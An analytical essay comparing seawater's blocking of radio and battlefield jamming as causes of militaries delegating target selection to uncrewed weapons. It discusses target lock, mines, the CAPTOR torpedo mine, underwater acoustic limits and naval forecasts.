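# Seawater and jamming as rival causes of autonomous attack by uncrewed weapons

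## Lost links and the degrees of lethal autonomy

An uncrewed weapon is an armed vehicle with nobody aboard. Usually a person directs it over a link, which carries commands to the vehicle and pictures or other data back. Seawater cuts this link for every submerged vehicle for as long as it stays down, while jamming over Ukraine cuts it for aerial drones some of the time, often close to the target. A weapon that loses contact with its operator has to turn back, finish an attack that a person began, or choose what to attack itself. Is seawater or jamming more likely to make armed forces allow that last option?

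The underwater machines are called uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs). The largest, extra-large UUVs (XLUUVs), are in effect small uncrewed submarines. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), dates the first use of UUVs in mine-warfare operations to 2003, in the Iraqi harbour of Umm Qasr. Most UUVs need some autonomy just to navigate, because GPS does not work underwater.

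The typical machine in the air is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that a pilot flies using video from its camera. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Most are now quadcopters with propellers nine or ten inches across, and crews can refit the same frame as a bomber, a scout or a radio relay.

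Jamming is radio noise that one side transmits to drown out the other side's control, video or satellite-navigation signals. The Christian Science Monitor likened it to a protective dome around the jammer. When a drone enters the dome, its pilot loses control and the drone misses. Armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) reported that by December 2025 jammers were so widespread that drones often went down short of the target.

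### Four degrees of control

People who argue about "autonomous weapons" often have quite different machines in mind. Asking who chooses the object each one hits, and when, helps distinguish them.

Under continuous control, a person picks the target and keeps directing the weapon as it flies. One example is the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone that a Ukrainian regiment launches in the south of the country. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes crews operating it over satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine. The distance hardly matters, but the crew's decisions stop reaching the drone if the connection is interrupted.

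Target lock lets a drone continue its attack through a short loss of connection. The pilot clicks on a target in the video picture, such as a bunker or a soldier, and the software memorises its image and follows it, even if it moves. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls the feature fairly standard on FPV drones and compares it to focus tracking in an ordinary camera. Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, traces Ukraine's interest in this kind of machine vision to drones that lost their signal before they arrived, so jamming does look like the cause here. The pilot chooses what to attack, and the software only judges whether the object now in the picture is the one the pilot clicked on. It can get this wrong when a vehicle drives through shadow or a soldier steps under trees.

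With target choice, a person sets the area, the time and the kind of target, and the machine picks which object to attack. This is close to the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), in which an "autonomous weapon" is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so its user cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or where or when.

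The aerial example is disputed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones searched for and attacked Russian soldiers on their own near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The journal's earlier report, *Line Crossed?* (2026), puts the death toll at two and describes the mission as a one-off. Kyiv has not confirmed any of this and officially says it fields no such weapons. Kokhanovskyy says the drones cut their own link. If so, jamming did not force them to operate autonomously that day, though the prospect of jamming may well have been the reason for the experiment.

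Mission-level autonomy goes further. The machine runs a whole mission out of contact, including the search, whether and when to attack, and what to do next. A hypothetical XLUUV with this degree of autonomy would leave harbour, look for warships in a strait, decide whether to torpedo one, and then move to another patrol area or go home. The nearest example in UNIDIR's paper is Sea Hunter, an American programme for an uncrewed surface vessel that was to find and trail quiet submarines for months at a time, but not attack them. For aerial weapons, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, and found nobody fielding a single weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes. One programmer described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", by which he meant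 tracking, assisted navigation and locking.

A higher degree of lethal autonomy does not always require a more capable machine. A sea mine, for example, has delegated lethal authority, which is permission, given in advance, for a machine to choose the target. A navy gives this permission when it lays a contact mine because, as UNIDIR points out, no human then controls when the mine detonates or which particular ship sets it off. The ICRC accordingly describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Yet a mine has no mission-level autonomy, since it does not search, steer or plan, and it cannot decide to hold off.

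The reverse case, a capable machine with no permission to kill, matters just as much for navies. A UUV can spend days alone mapping a seabed or listening for ships, then hand over its data when it surfaces or a crew recovers it. It needs no permission to kill because the people who read the data decide whether to attack. Navies have long let mines select targets, but it is still unclear whether they, or the users of drones, will give the same permission to vehicles that move and search.

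### What a weapon can do when the link fails

A weapon that loses its link has four options: try to restore the link, abort, finish locking onto a target, or choose a target.

Civil drones, which have no targets to attack, use only the first two. *DesCert* (2022), a research report on designing software for certification, describes a routine for a drone that has gone three seconds without the regular "heartbeat" message from its ground station. The drone flies to a preset rally point, loiters there and tries for five seconds to re-establish a stable connection. If that fails, it ends the mission and returns to its launch point. After three such losses it returns regardless, because the link is considered unreliable. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) sets out four escalating responses. The drone hovers if the outage is temporary, returns to base if the loss of communication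 is permanent, and makes an emergency landing if navigation has also failed. As a last resort, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

Jamming can interfere with more than one of these fallbacks. *UB-ANC Drone* (2015), which describes a research drone for testing radio networks, notes that the automatic return needs a satellite-navigation fix but the automatic landing does not. Russian jammers target satellite navigation as well as the video and command channels. A drone that loses all of them over enemy lines may therefore be unable to return, and landing on the spot would give it to the enemy. Some drones navigate without a signal by matching camera images to stored maps, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. In principle, these drones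 could use the same method to fly home.

A lost link can often be restored, though doing so has drawbacks. Over land, operators can avoid losing it by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A UUV can come up and raise an antenna, but its operators may prefer to keep it hidden, so silence at sea is partly a physical limit and partly a choice. UNIDIR separates whether communication underwater is possible from whether it is desirable, since a silent vehicle is harder to find and harder to interfere with.

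The third option, finishing a target lock, is possible only if a person saw the object and picked it before the link failed. An FPV pilot whose picture breaks up just before impact has usually had the chance to do that. If a UUV has been submerged since it left port, nobody ashore has seen what its sensors have found, so there is no lock to finish. The exception is a target that stays put, such as a pier or a ship under long repair, which a person can pick before launch.

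So a lost link forces delegation only when the weapon cannot restore the link, abort or finish a lock, or when the commander finds those options unacceptable. These conditions are hard to meet, and plenty of delegation could happen without them. An army that delegates to make up for a shortage of soldiers, for example, would do so even with a perfect link. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and a drone developer in its National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator direct strikes on several targets at once.

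### Time, warning and the cost of turning back

Whether the first three options are useful depends on how long the weapon is out of contact, whether its commander can foresee the loss of contact, and what would be given up by aborting.

The gap in the first of these is very large. The table gives illustrative figures for one plausible drone and one plausible UUV. The 500-metre figure comes from a guidance module made by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* that the module hands the last 500 metres of flight to an onboard computer. Litnarovych, also working from the company's announcement, writes that pilots often lose contact during that stretch.

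| | FPV drone | UUV |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | link fails 500 m from the target, at 25 m/s | seven days submerged, at 3 knots |
| Time out of contact | 500 ÷ 25 = 20 seconds | 7 × 86,400 = 604,800 seconds |
| Distance travelled alone | 500 m | 3 × 168 = 504 nautical miles (about 933 km) |
| How far a target could move meanwhile | 200 m, for a vehicle at 10 m/s | 2,520 nautical miles, for a ship at 15 knots |

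The UUV is alone about 30,000 times as long as the drone, which is without its pilot for 20 seconds. In that time the target vehicle may move 200 metres, but this matters little because the camera is following it. A more serious problem is that the software would not detect some things a pilot would notice, such as a soldier raising his hands or a passer-by who walks nearly 30 metres and ends up next to the target. With a working link, the pilot could break off the attack. But the war, the orders and the front line are almost certainly the same as when he clicked.

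Nearly everything the commander knew can go out of date in seven days. The warship she had in mind may be on the other side of an ocean, and a neutral freighter may be where it was. UNIDIR's paper raises this concern about "lay and wait" missions, during which political aims may shift or the conflict may end, and it raises the question of how anyone would know that a silent system was still working as intended. The only human judgement about a moving ship that stays valid for a week is a description, such as "this class of vessel, in this area, until this date", and a weapon that attacks on a description is choosing the target itself. A UUV hunting ships therefore has very few options between coming home to report and full delegation, whereas an aerial weapon has target lock as an intermediate option.

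That compromise works only at short range. According to CSIS, onboard software recognises targets from about 1 kilometre away on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions, or 40 to 80 seconds of flight at 25 m/s. If a jammer breaks the link further out, the pilot can't choose a target, which creates pressure to let the drone search for one itself.

The predictability of a lost link affects autonomy less simply than its duration does. A navy knows before launch that its UUV will be out of contact, and roughly for how long, so it can give the vehicle a job that needs no lethal decision, or write careful attack orders and have lawyers review them. A drone crew knows that jamming is likely but not when it will start, so the drone must carry instructions on every flight for anything it is to do alone. This seems to favour narrow standing permissions for drones and broader, more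 deliberate ones for UUVs, if navies grant them at all.

Jamming creates the strongest pressure for autonomous attack when aborting would waste the weapon. CSIS gives success rates of around 10 to 20 percent for drones that rely on manual control and a stable link, and 70 to 80 percent for those with autonomous navigation. If attempts are independent, the expected number of drones per hit is one divided by the success rate, which gives five to ten with manual control and fewer than two with autonomous navigation. The paper's own estimate is similar, at eight or nine drones against one or two. These numbers rest on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest, and they run only to 2024, but even half the improvement would be a strong reason not to turn back. An FPV drone that aborts is usually lost, whereas a UUV that turns back without attacking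 is still useful, as is what it heard on the way. Its owner loses the chance to attack a ship, which may be a large loss in wartime and almost none in peacetime.

Ukraine's long-range strike drones suggest that no single variable explains how much autonomy a weapon is given. The cheaper ones fly far beyond radio contact and can be alone for hours, so their time out of contact is much closer to a UUV's than an FPV drone's is. Yet the Kyiv Independent saw no chance of Ukraine letting them select their own targets any time soon, because they spend too long over Russian cities and civilians.

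## What seawater lets through, and the naval weapons built to attack without contact

Salt makes seawater a good conductor of electricity, and radio waves do not travel far in a conductor. A passing wave drives charged particles in the water back and forth, which turns the wave's energy into heat. Higher-frequency waves lose their energy over a shorter distance.

Engineers express this as a skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength drops to about 37 percent of its starting value. In seawater,

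skin depth (metres) ≈ 503 / √(σf)

where σ is the conductivity of the water, near 4 siemens per metre, and f is the frequency in hertz. Each skin depth costs 8.7 decibels (dB), which leaves a little under a seventh of the power. Decibels add up, so ten skin depths cost 87 dB and leave about one part in 500 million.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss over 10 m of seawater | Wavelength in air |
|---|---|---|---|
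| 76 Hz | 503 ÷ √304 ≈ 29 m | 3 dB (half the power remains) | about 3,900 km |
| 20 kHz | 503 ÷ √80,000 ≈ 1.8 m | 49 dB (one part in 77,000 remains) | 15 km |
| 100 MHz | 503 ÷ √400,000,000 ≈ 2.5 cm | about 3,450 dB (nothing usable remains) | 3 m |

GPS and the video from an FPV drone both use frequencies well above 100 MHz. A UUV loses both signals almost as soon as it dives, and no plausible increase in transmitter power would restore them.

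Radio at 3 to 30 kHz reaches only a few tens of metres down, and going deeper takes frequencies below 300 Hz, according to *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Furgolle, 2026). Reaching even a few tens of metres can require enormous power. At 20 kHz, 20 metres of seawater weakens the signal by 98 dB, to roughly one part in six billion. At 3 kHz, where the skin depth is 4.6 metres, the loss over the same distance is 38 dB.

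Low-frequency transmitters need very large antennas, because an antenna radiates efficiently only if its length is a fair fraction of the wavelength. At 76 Hz, a quarter of the wavelength is nearly 1,000 km. Furgolle gives antenna lengths from several kilometres to several thousand, which no small vehicle could carry. A navy can build a very long antenna on land, and a submarine can receive the signal on a trailing wire far shorter than the wavelength because the shore station supplies the power. The submarine cannot reply in the same band, so nearly all the traffic runs from shore to sea.

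Low-frequency radio also carries little information. A radio signal carries information by changing, and the width of its band limits how fast it can change. A channel centred on 76 Hz is a few hertz wide at best. If it carries one bit per second, a coded order of 20 bits takes 20 seconds, while a one-megabyte image (8 million bits) would take 93 days.

A navy could use a signal like this to cancel a UUV's permission to attack, provided the vehicle was listening at a suitable depth, but the navy would not know whether the cancellation had arrived. Nor would the signal let a person look at a ship and choose it as a target, because the vehicle cannot send a picture back over it.

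### Sound, light and the surface

Sound is the only signal that can cross kilometres of seawater from a transmitter small enough for a UUV, and people have long used it to steer underwater vehicles. Furgolle describes SPURV, a research vehicle that the US Office of Naval Research funded in the 1950s and the University of Washington controlled by sound. The vehicle could dive to 3,000 metres and run for four hours.

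Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. A question and its answer take 13.3 seconds, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 100 metres. Nobody could fly an FPV drone with that delay, but it would make little difference to an officer deciding whether to attack a freighter.

The bigger difficulties are range and data. Low-frequency sound goes further because water absorbs less of it, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in a review of a Navy sonar. But low frequencies again carry less data. Sound also bends as it passes through layers of different temperature, pressure and salinity, so it may miss the receiver.

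Echoes also interfere with the signal. If a UUV and its receiver are 10 km apart and both are 100 metres down, a pulse that bounces off the surface halfway between them travels about 2 metres further than one that goes straight, and arrives 1.3 milliseconds later. If the UUV sends 1,000 bits per second one after another, each bit lasts one millisecond, so its echo overlaps the bits that follow. Engineers call this multipath. They can correct for some of it, but this takes processing and spare capacity, and the paths keep changing as the vehicle and the waves move.

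*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) describes acoustic modems as slow, subject to delay, and prone to noise and interference. It concludes that a submerged UUV has to make its planning and control decisions on board. Those decisions are about avoiding obstacles and correcting a route, so the conclusion does not show that the vehicle must also decide what to attack.

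How far the data limit forces that further step depends on what a person needs to see. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte image takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and a ship at 15 knots covers 33 nautical miles in that time. A 10-kilobyte thumbnail takes 80 seconds. A 100-byte text report with a bearing, a probable ship type and a confidence level takes less than a second, plus the signal's travel time. So a person within acoustic range could approve an attack on a ship without waiting for hours. But the shorter the message, the more that person has to trust the machine's identification, and someone who receives only "probable frigate, 85 percent" has to decide without seeing the ship.

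Acoustic signals also expose the sender. An enemy with a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) can pick them up, so a vehicle that replies to messages every few minutes shows the enemy where to search. Short, faint or irregular transmissions reduce this risk, but they further reduce the range or the data rate.

Light can carry far more data than sound, and a narrow beam is hard to intercept. But water absorbs and scatters light, including the laser light that some underwater modems use, so its useful range is tens of metres, perhaps a little over a hundred in very clear water, and much less in a muddy harbour. That is enough for a UUV unloading data at a dock or to a passing vehicle, but too short for one on patrol.

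A UUV that needs a fast connection over a long distance has to get an antenna into the air. Surfacing lets it use ordinary satellite communication but exposes its hull to radar, cameras and passing boats. A telescopic mast exposes less, although the vehicle has to stay just below the surface and its radio transmissions can still reveal its position. Towing an antenna or a tethered buoy lets the vehicle run somewhat deeper, but slows it and leaves something at or near the surface that a searcher could find. Furgolle thinks none of these methods suits small vehicles particularly well.

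A UUV can also release a buoy and leave before the buoy transmits. With an hour's delay at 3 knots, the vehicle could be anywhere within 3 nautical miles of the buoy, an area of about 97 square kilometres. This protects the vehicle reasonably well when it only needs to send a report, but it is a poor way to ask permission because the vehicle is no longer there to receive the reply.

A relay can keep a UUV in contact with its operators. It might be an uncrewed boat with an acoustic modem below the waterline and a satellite antenna above it. If the modem works over 10 km, an enemy who spots the boat knows only that a UUV may be somewhere in the surrounding 314 square kilometres. But the navy has to protect the relay in the same waters, and the enemy is usually looking for boats in any waters where a UUV needs to hide.

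The limits on underwater communication have changed little in the past decade. In 2015 UNIDIR wrote that undersea communication was improving but still worked only over limited ranges. In January 2026 Furgolle called broadband or long-range underwater links unrealistic with current technology, and he considered the sea's physical constraints as relevant as they had been in the 1960s. He expects research on acoustic, optical, magnetic and quantum methods to speed up, however. NATO has tried out a common standard for giving tasks to underwater drones and receiving their reports, including in the Baltic. The standard will help vehicles from different makers communicate, but it will not remove the physical limits that seawater imposes.

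So far, poor communication has restricted the tasks navies give their UUVs more than it has expanded the decisions they leave to the vehicles. Furgolle writes that the "autonomy" of today's underwater drones mostly amounts, in practice, to remote operation or supervision. He also regards communication as essential for military use, since commanders want the data promptly and want to send new instructions when the situation changes.

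### Mines and torpedoes

Navies long ago made a different choice for weapons that do not come back, letting them attack without communicating with an operator. *US Navy Mines* (2025), published by the U.S. Navy, dates American use of sea mines to the Revolutionary War, more than a century before radio.

A typical moored contact mine is a buoyant case of explosive, held below the surface by a cable, with soft metal horns sticking out. When a hull bends a horn, it breaks a glass tube of acid inside, and the acid activates a small battery that fires the detonator. Anything large enough to bend a horn will set off the mine, whether it is a hospital ship or a cruiser. Governments were already worried about this by 1907, when a convention required free-floating mines to disable themselves within an hour.

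An influence mine detonates when its sensors detect a ship nearby, without contact. The National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001) lists sound, magnetic field, electric field and pressure as the influences these sensors can use. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving ship lowers the water pressure beneath it. Designers can set a mine to detonate only when it detects several of these signals at once. A minesweeper can tow equipment that imitates a ship's magnetism and noise, but the pressure change of a large moving hull is much harder to imitate, so a mine that requires all three signals is harder to sweep. Requiring several signals also helps prevent the mine from detonating in response to vessels that are too small or of the wrong type.

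*Target profiles* (2020), by the British advocacy group Article 36, contrasts weapons that apply force to a "what" with weapons for which a commander has specified exactly where and when the force should fall. An artillery shell is the second kind, since it lands at a chosen place and time whatever is there. An influence mine is the first kind, since it attacks whatever fits its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that stands in for a kind of target. Its commander knows the place but not which ship will come or on what day.

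Mines can be very effective without sophisticated decision-making. According to the U.S. Navy, American aircraft dropped more than 12,000 mines in Japan's shipping routes and harbour approaches during the Second World War, sinking 650 ships. That is more than 18 mines per ship, though mines also work by keeping ships in port. The National Research Council pointed out that any suspected minefield forces a captain to choose between delay, diversion and a danger he cannot measure. A navy that wants this effect does not need sophisticated mines, and it loses little by being unable to communicate with them.

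Homing torpedoes instead steered towards the sound of their targets. The American Mk-24, nicknamed "Fido", first saw combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it against German U-boats, and it steered using hydrophones around its middle. The German Zaunkönig, or Wren, ran straight for 400 metres after launch and then switched on two hydrophones, which guided it towards the sound of a ship's propeller.

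Nobody could call back either torpedo once it was in the water. Yet Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count the Wren among weapons with a human "in the loop", because a U-boat crew found a ship and then fired at it. The seeker only corrected the aim. Scharre and Horowitz add that crews did not send the Wren into the open ocean to look for ships, because that would have wasted a torpedo.

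That makes the homing torpedo similar to a weapon with target lock, though its lock was much looser than a modern drone's. The Wren followed propeller noise and would have followed the wrong propeller if that one was louder. The captain reduced this risk by choosing when and in which direction to fire.

Wire guidance reduced the risk further by restoring the link. A wire-guided torpedo unspools a thin insulated wire behind it. The wire carries commands from the submarine and sonar data from the torpedo, and its insulation keeps the seawater from weakening the signal. A torpedo travelling at 55 knots takes about 12 minutes to cover 20 km, and during that time the crew can redirect it to another ship or abandon the attack. If the wire breaks, or the crew cuts it so the submarine can manoeuvre, the torpedo can continue with its own sonar. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones use the same idea in the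 air.

The US Navy brought its wire-guided Mark 48 torpedo into service in 1972, seven years before it fielded a torpedo that launched itself. It was building both kinds of weapon in the same decade for the same opaque sea, and it used wire guidance where a crew would be close enough to control the torpedo through a wire.

### CAPTOR, from laying to attack

The torpedo that launched itself was the Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo". It was a mine with a homing torpedo in place of the usual explosive charge, and the US Navy intended it for Soviet submarines. An attack would have gone like this:

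1. An aircraft, a submarine or a surface ship lays the mine. Military Periscope, a defence reference service, describes a container that holds the torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, with an anchor attached.
2. The anchor drops to the seabed on its cable, and the container floats upright above it at a preset depth.
3. An arming delay runs out. The mine then listens with passive sonar, which makes no sound of its own, and can go on doing so for weeks or months.
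4. The analyser compares each passing sound with its library. According to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from the association of a US patrol squadron, it ignores surface vessels and the signatures of friendly submarines.
5. If the sound matches a hostile submarine, the container releases its torpedo. A patent for a weapon of this design, *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, includes an extra check, in which the casing switches on an active sonar to classify the target before it opens.
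6. The torpedo swims out, homes in on the submarine and explodes against the hull. It can run about 8,000 yards (7.3 km) at 28 knots or a little more, so the chase lasts eight and a half minutes at most.

People chose the stretch of water, the date the CAPTOR mine became active and the sounds it would attack, but not the particular submarine. That makes CAPTOR a clear case of target choice with delegated lethal authority. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, takes much the same view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, classing CAPTOR as an autonomous weapon of the "static search" type.

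Work judges that the risk of hitting the wrong target was extremely low because there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine listened only for one type of acoustic signature and ignored surface ships, and friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them.

These reasons are mostly convincing for the Cold War, but they leave out neutral submarines. India sailed Soviet-built boats, and its crews would not have had the American charts. UNIDIR notes that nobody updated a CAPTOR's signatures after it was laid. If a neutral navy had bought a Soviet submarine after that, the signatures could not have been changed to account for it.

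There is also little evidence that the arrangement was safe, because the war for which the US Navy built CAPTOR never came. The Navy fielded the mine in 1979. In 2001 the National Research Council described it as obsolescent and reported that the Navy was withdrawing most of its stock. The council also reported that the United States had attempted no significant mining since 1972, when it mined Haiphong and other North Vietnamese harbours. CAPTOR's record therefore shows that a navy was willing to delegate an attack on a submarine to a machine in a future war, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the machine would have chosen correctly. The Navy is now developing a similar moored torpedo called Hammerhead.

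### What a mine decides

Some defenders of autonomous weapons treat CAPTOR as proof that the debate is already settled. In *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice*, an Atlantic Council article, Hammes (2023) writes that the United States has had fully autonomous weapons since at least 1979, when it fielded CAPTOR. He also cites the Quickstrike family of air-dropped influence mines, which are still in Navy service and select their targets with onboard sensors.

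If "fully autonomous" means that no person picks the individual vessel, Hammes is right about both weapons, but his date is much too late, because the first contact mine would also qualify, and it had no computer. If the phrase means that the machine searches for targets and determines whether to attack them, CAPTOR doesn't qualify either. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish a machine's complexity from its relationship with its users and from the importance of the task they give it. They observe that a mine and a toaster both work with simple switches and no human in the loop, but pose very different risks. By the same reasoning, navies that have accepted mines for more than a century need not accept a vehicle with far more freedom.

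Three things that a mine does not decide are its place, its pursuit and its purpose.

People decide where a minefield goes and know afterwards where it is, so they can mark it on charts, keep their own ships out and warn everyone else. The National Research Council points out that an enemy who has received a warning and sails in anyway shares the responsibility for what happens. No navy could give an equally useful warning about an armed UUV that moves around, except by declaring a whole sea dangerous. Its own submarines also would not know exactly which water to avoid, which removes one of Work's three safeguards.

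An ordinary mine does not pursue its target, and CAPTOR's torpedo did so only briefly. If the torpedo's 7.3 km run was the weapon's reach, each CAPTOR threatened a circle of about 168 square kilometres. A UUV with the same reach that travels 504 nautical miles in a week threatens nearly 14,000 square kilometres, or about 80 times as much. It will meet far more vessels than a mine would, including many that the people who wrote its instructions did not think of.

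People also set the purpose of a minefield, and the mines cannot change it. A mine laid to close a strait keeps it closed after a ceasefire unless somebody disarms it or its own timer does, because it cannot detect that the war is over. It also cannot decide to widen the war. A UUV with mission-level autonomy would have to judge whether a particular attack still served its orders, and it could carry out an attack that did not or withhold one that did.

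The US National Research Council recommended remote control of minefields, with an acoustic link as the main enabling technology. Commanders could then switch mines on and off, disarm them permanently or adjust the signatures as new intelligence came in. The council called this control critical for policy and legal questions and for use in a crisis. The official US mine warfare plan also called for it, although the Navy had not funded the work. This suggests that navies delegated to mines because they had no practical way to stay in contact, and that at least some would take control back if they could.

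CAPTOR is also much better evidence for seawater as a cause of delegation than for speed, the cause usually given. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* cites CAPTOR in support of "human-starts-the-loop" weapons, for attacks that happen too fast for people to keep up. But CAPTOR might wait for months, and a submarine takes many minutes to pass, so an officer with a working link could comfortably have decided whether to attack.

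The American military does not treat mines as a general precedent for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons excludes both mines and munitions that an operator guides by wire (annotated copy in CNAS, 2023). An official who wanted to arm a searching UUV therefore could not justify it simply by citing the CAPTOR mine.

A closer precedent is a flying weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s. A crew fired it towards a ship whose position they knew only roughly. If the missile did not find a ship at the end of its flight, it began a radar search of the area the target could have reached in the meantime. Work classes it as an autonomous weapon that searches within bounds. The Navy never used it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. The Navy therefore accepted a moving weapon that searched for surface ships, but only for the last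 part of a single flight, and only after people had found a particular enemy ship to target.

On land the Pentagon was more cautious. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that would hunt for mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), almost exactly the area of CAPTOR's circle. It passed its tests, but Work reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

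The two areas are so similar in size that size alone cannot explain why the Pentagon accepted one weapon and refused the other. Missile launchers share roads with civilian lorries, whereas in 1979 almost anything that sounded like a Soviet submarine was one. The lack of civilian traffic in the deep sea probably did as much as the lack of a communications link to make CAPTOR acceptable. An XLUUV sent to hunt surface ships would have the same trouble communicating, but it would also have to distinguish its targets from tankers, ferries and fishing boats.

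## The forecast that the sea would come first, and the missions navies chose, 2000 to 2021

In the mid-2010s, a few writers on military robots expected autonomous weapons to arrive first at sea. They reasoned partly that a submerged weapon is hard to contact and has few civilians near it, the same features that had made the CAPTOR mine acceptable. UNIDIR reported in 2015 that experts thought fully autonomous weapons were likely to appear first at sea, a relatively "uncluttered" setting.

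UNIDIR supported this with an article by George Lucas, an ethicist and emeritus professor at the US Naval Academy. But *Automated warfare* had made a weaker claim, that some of the most promising developments in military robotics would probably come on and under the sea. Lucas did have fighting in mind, since his examples were surface combat and anti-submarine warfare. However, calling developments at sea promising does not imply that they would come first, and a robot can help to hunt a submarine without making the decision to sink it.

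In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) made the case more fully, and expected naval operations to be the next frontier for robotic weapons over the coming decade or decades. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher who helped found a group that wants to ban lethal autonomous systems, and the two men described their perspectives as somewhat contrasting, which gives their agreement some weight. However, both had taken part in the 2014 meeting that fed into UNIDIR's paper, and Lucas had reviewed its text, so the three publications mostly repeat one forecast rather than reaching it independently.

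### Why the sea looked easier

Blocked communication was the most distinctive reason to expect autonomy at sea first. UNIDIR wrote that autonomy is attractive for underwater systems because they are difficult to contact. Sparrow and Lucas called autonomy a requirement for an effective uncrewed submersible, because anything it transmits may reveal its presence and location.

Again, this supports autonomy in steering much better than autonomy in attack. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank*, a news report on UNIDIR's paper, did not distinguish the two. It described the sea as ripe for robot warriors because remote control is harder there, but its example was a vehicle that scouts underwater for days, then surfaces to send its data and receive new instructions.

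Only one of the usual reasons, the small number of civilians, bears directly on attack. Sparrow and Lucas pointed out that there is almost no commercial traffic beneath the surface, and that the few civilian submersibles mostly work around oil rigs and cables. They also thought sonar and radar could tell warships from civilian ships better than sensors on land could tell fighters from bystanders. They concluded that if robots ever become able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, it will be at sea. Their argument is about where this would happen first and leaves open whether it will happen soon.

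The rest of the case for uncrewed submersibles concerned long missions and the cost of crews. They do not have to return to port to change crews or take on oxygen, and they can be smaller and quieter than crewed submarines. UNIDIR added that fuel prices were rising, that crews were expensive to keep at sea, and that people find long submarine missions unpleasant. Lucas recalled how American and Soviet submarines shadowed each other during the Cold War, and thought no navy could still afford to do that routinely.

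These are reasons to replace sailors, though, and a navy makes the same savings whether or not the machine has permission to kill. In Lucas's own scenario, for example, one crewed vessel is the command centre for several UUVs near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Each UUV has orders to search, find, report, and then either continue or return. One of them catches a foreign submarine surveying the seabed, and the submarine flees into a third country's marine sanctuary.

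A human commander would either ask headquarters for clearance to follow the submarine or break off, and Lucas thought that programmers could easily make the UUV do the same. But a submerged UUV may be unable to ask, and then it can only break off, which loses the submarine but kills nobody. UNIDIR cited the article for a forecast about autonomous weapons, but the article's main example is a scout that breaks off when it cannot get permission to follow.

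### The paradox of silence

UNIDIR distinguishes between whether underwater communication is possible and whether it is desirable. Better modems would make it more possible but not more desirable, since a navy with a perfect modem might still order its UUV to stay silent to avoid detection.

UNIDIR considered silence both the greatest strategic advantage of an armed UUV and the most worrying thing about it. While the vehicle is silent, its owner cannot update its mission, check that it works or find out where it is. The owner would need to do all of these things to obey the laws of war, hold somebody accountable and respond to events.

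A broadcast cancellation, which a UUV can receive without revealing itself, would only partly resolve the paradox. It could stop an attack if the war ended during the mission, but nobody would learn that the vehicle had mistaken a ferry for a frigate unless it transmitted.

### Doubts about the empty sea

UNIDIR reported the claim about "uncluttered" waters and then criticised it. It compared the ocean to outer space, which is almost entirely empty but has a few crowded orbits that everybody wants to use. Most of the ocean contains no ships, but the parts worth fighting over are busy or contested. UNIDIR named the Red Sea, the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, and the melting Arctic. The average density of shipping is a poor guide to the risk to civilians, since a navy would send an armed UUV to wherever the ships are.

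The clutter will probably also get worse as companies and navies put more uncrewed vehicles in the water. A machine that identifies ships by sound needs a catalogue of sounds, and UNIDIR worried that new objects might multiply faster than anyone could record them. The catalogue also becomes outdated, because a ship's noise changes as its parts wear out or after a refit.

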